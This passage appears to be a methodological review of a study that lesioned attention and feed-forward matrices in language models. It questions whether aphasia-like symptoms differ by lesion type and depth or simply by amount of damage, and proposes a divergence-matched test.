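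A ratio of 1.27 may still be consistent with a useful difference. If random variation and the real difference are independent, their squares add, and the real difference would be about √(17.3² − 13.5²), or 11 points. But the researchers ran this test in two layers where key and feed-forward lesions had already looked different, so this estimate probably overstates the difference in a typical layer.

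The choice of scorer raises a more serious doubt about which symptoms differ. On one set of outputs, key and feed-forward lesions were 9.16 points apart in Gemini's scores and 9.86 points apart in Gemma 4's. These distances are similar, but they don't measure the direction of the difference. The cosine between the two difference vectors was −0.38, so the scorers tended to disagree about which lesions produced more of which symptoms. A Qwen model's scores agreed with Gemini's hardly more than expected by chance.

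Simple text features, which need no scorer, also differed between attention and feed-forward lesions across the 360 strata (p < 0.0003), so the difference doesn't come entirely from Gemini's judgements. But these features include the share of very short responses and the amount of repetition, both of which could change with the amount of damage.

The average over all strata may also understate the effect where lesions matter most, because it includes many lesions that did almost nothing, particularly in later layers. The distance more than doubled when the whole matrix was zeroed. In a model with seven billion weights, lesioning a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Lesioning several layers at once, at a severity of 0.25, caused repetition in 41% of responses for gate lesions and 2% for key lesions. Key lesions stayed near the intact rate until severity reached 0.75. The model can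 therefore lose much more of its key matrices than of its gate matrices before it starts repeating itself, but key lesions may cause the same symptoms once they are severe enough, so the difference may only be one of degree.

Roll and colleagues claim less than their headline result might suggest. They say their controls make it less likely that feed-forward lesions are just larger, but do not perfectly match the two kinds of lesion across all models and layers. They treat individual symptoms as descriptions of text under one scorer, and they used one mask for most partial lesions. Their evidence supports a small average difference between attention and feed-forward lesions at equal severity, but does not establish how much of that difference would remain at equal damage.

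The comparison with people has a similar limitation, because the people had done different tasks and the analysis did not match their overall impairment to that of the models. The researchers scored 6,000 responses from people with and without aphasia the same way as the models' responses, and found very different mixtures of symptoms. Meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human responses but in only 14.4% of the models'. This difference is still a good reason not to call a lesioned model aphasic because a few of its symptoms resemble a patient's.

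### Does depth change the kind of symptom?

The paper also reports that symptoms depend on lesion depth. At severities of 0.75 and 1, several semantic symptoms, such as unclear meaning, were most common after lesions in the first half of the network. Missing function words, missing word endings and short, simplified sentences peaked after lesions in the very first layers. False starts, halting speech and sound-based errors peaked around 60% of the way through the network. The researchers suggest that early layers may handle meaning and grammar, while later layers, which are closer to the output, handle the details of putting them into words.

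The same lesions also did more damage in early layers. Beyond about 70% of the network's depth, they had almost no effect on any symptom. A symptom that appears only under heavy damage would therefore peak in early layers even if no layer specialised in anything.

Heavy damage alone would not explain why false starts peak later. If early lesions cause more missing words and middle-layer lesions cause more false starts, the pattern is a crossed double dissociation, which a single quantity of damage cannot produce if both symptoms always increase with it. But false starts may not always increase with damage. A model has to produce something like a sentence before it can restart one, so heavy damage could make false starts rarer. In this invented example, the rates depend only on the amount of damage:

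| Lesioned layer | Damage (0 to 1) | Missing words | False starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9 | 40% | 5% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 5% | 20% |
| Late | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |

Missing words peak early and false starts peak in the middle, although the layers differ only in how much damage a lesion there does.

Symptoms in the study could become less frequent as lesions become more severe. When the researchers lesioned the gate matrix in 13 layers of Gemma, raising the severity from 0.75 to 1 reduced the share of responses with any symptom from 100% to 90%. The average rate for repetition, fixed phrases and drifting off topic fell from 80% to 62%. At a severity of 1, the model produced little more than punctuation. The existing data could show whether false starts follow the same curve. If lesions in one early layer caused more false starts at moderate severity than at full severity, an explanation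 based only on damage would be much more credible.

In the statistical test of the depth pattern, symptoms in the same category, such as grammar, had more similar depth curves than symptoms in different categories, with average correlations of 0.521 and 0.226 (p = 0.0004). The test does not show whether this is due to specialised layers, a shared sensitivity to damage, or a tendency for one garbled response to be labelled with several related symptoms.

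The chart of symptoms by depth also stretches each symptom's curve to the same range, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% looks as large as one from 10% to 50%. Sound-based errors appeared in only about 0.2% of lesioned outputs on average. If the rate were the same at the two higher severities, each such symptom would occur in about 50 of roughly 25,000 responses. Those 50 would be spread over all depths and five models, so the location of the symptom's peak would be very uncertain.

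The appendices do not compare depths at equal damage. The researchers also allowed matches from other layers in a variant of the matching on divergence and hidden-state change, but each pair still compared a feed-forward lesion with an attention lesion. The paper lists its depth charts among the exploratory results that suggest hypotheses for future work, although its introduction says that semantic and syntactic deficits are "reliably and surprisingly localized to earlier layers".

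A test of the hypothesis could work as follows:

1. Choose one matrix, such as the gate matrix, and lesion it in every layer at many closely spaced severities, with several random masks for each.
2. Measure the KL divergence from the intact model at every token of a fixed set of texts, and average it.
3. Group the lesions into narrow ranges of divergence, and keep only the ranges that contain lesions from both of the depths being compared.
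4. Within each range, compare the symptom rates at the two depths, then average the differences with equal weights.
5. Repeat the comparison with pairs of lesions from the same layer that differ only in their masks, to measure how much variation to expect without any effect of depth.

Early lesions would need low severities to match later ones. Lesions in the last third of the network might never do enough damage to be matched, in which case the comparison would have to stop at the middle layers. The researcher should also repeat the comparison with hidden-state change in place of divergence, because matching on either consequence of a lesion can introduce its own bias.

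If the depth pattern comes only from the amount of damage, lesions with the same divergence should produce similar rates of missing words and false starts at every depth. If the layers specialise as the paper suggests, early lesions should still cause more missing words and fewer false starts than middle-layer lesions with the same divergence.
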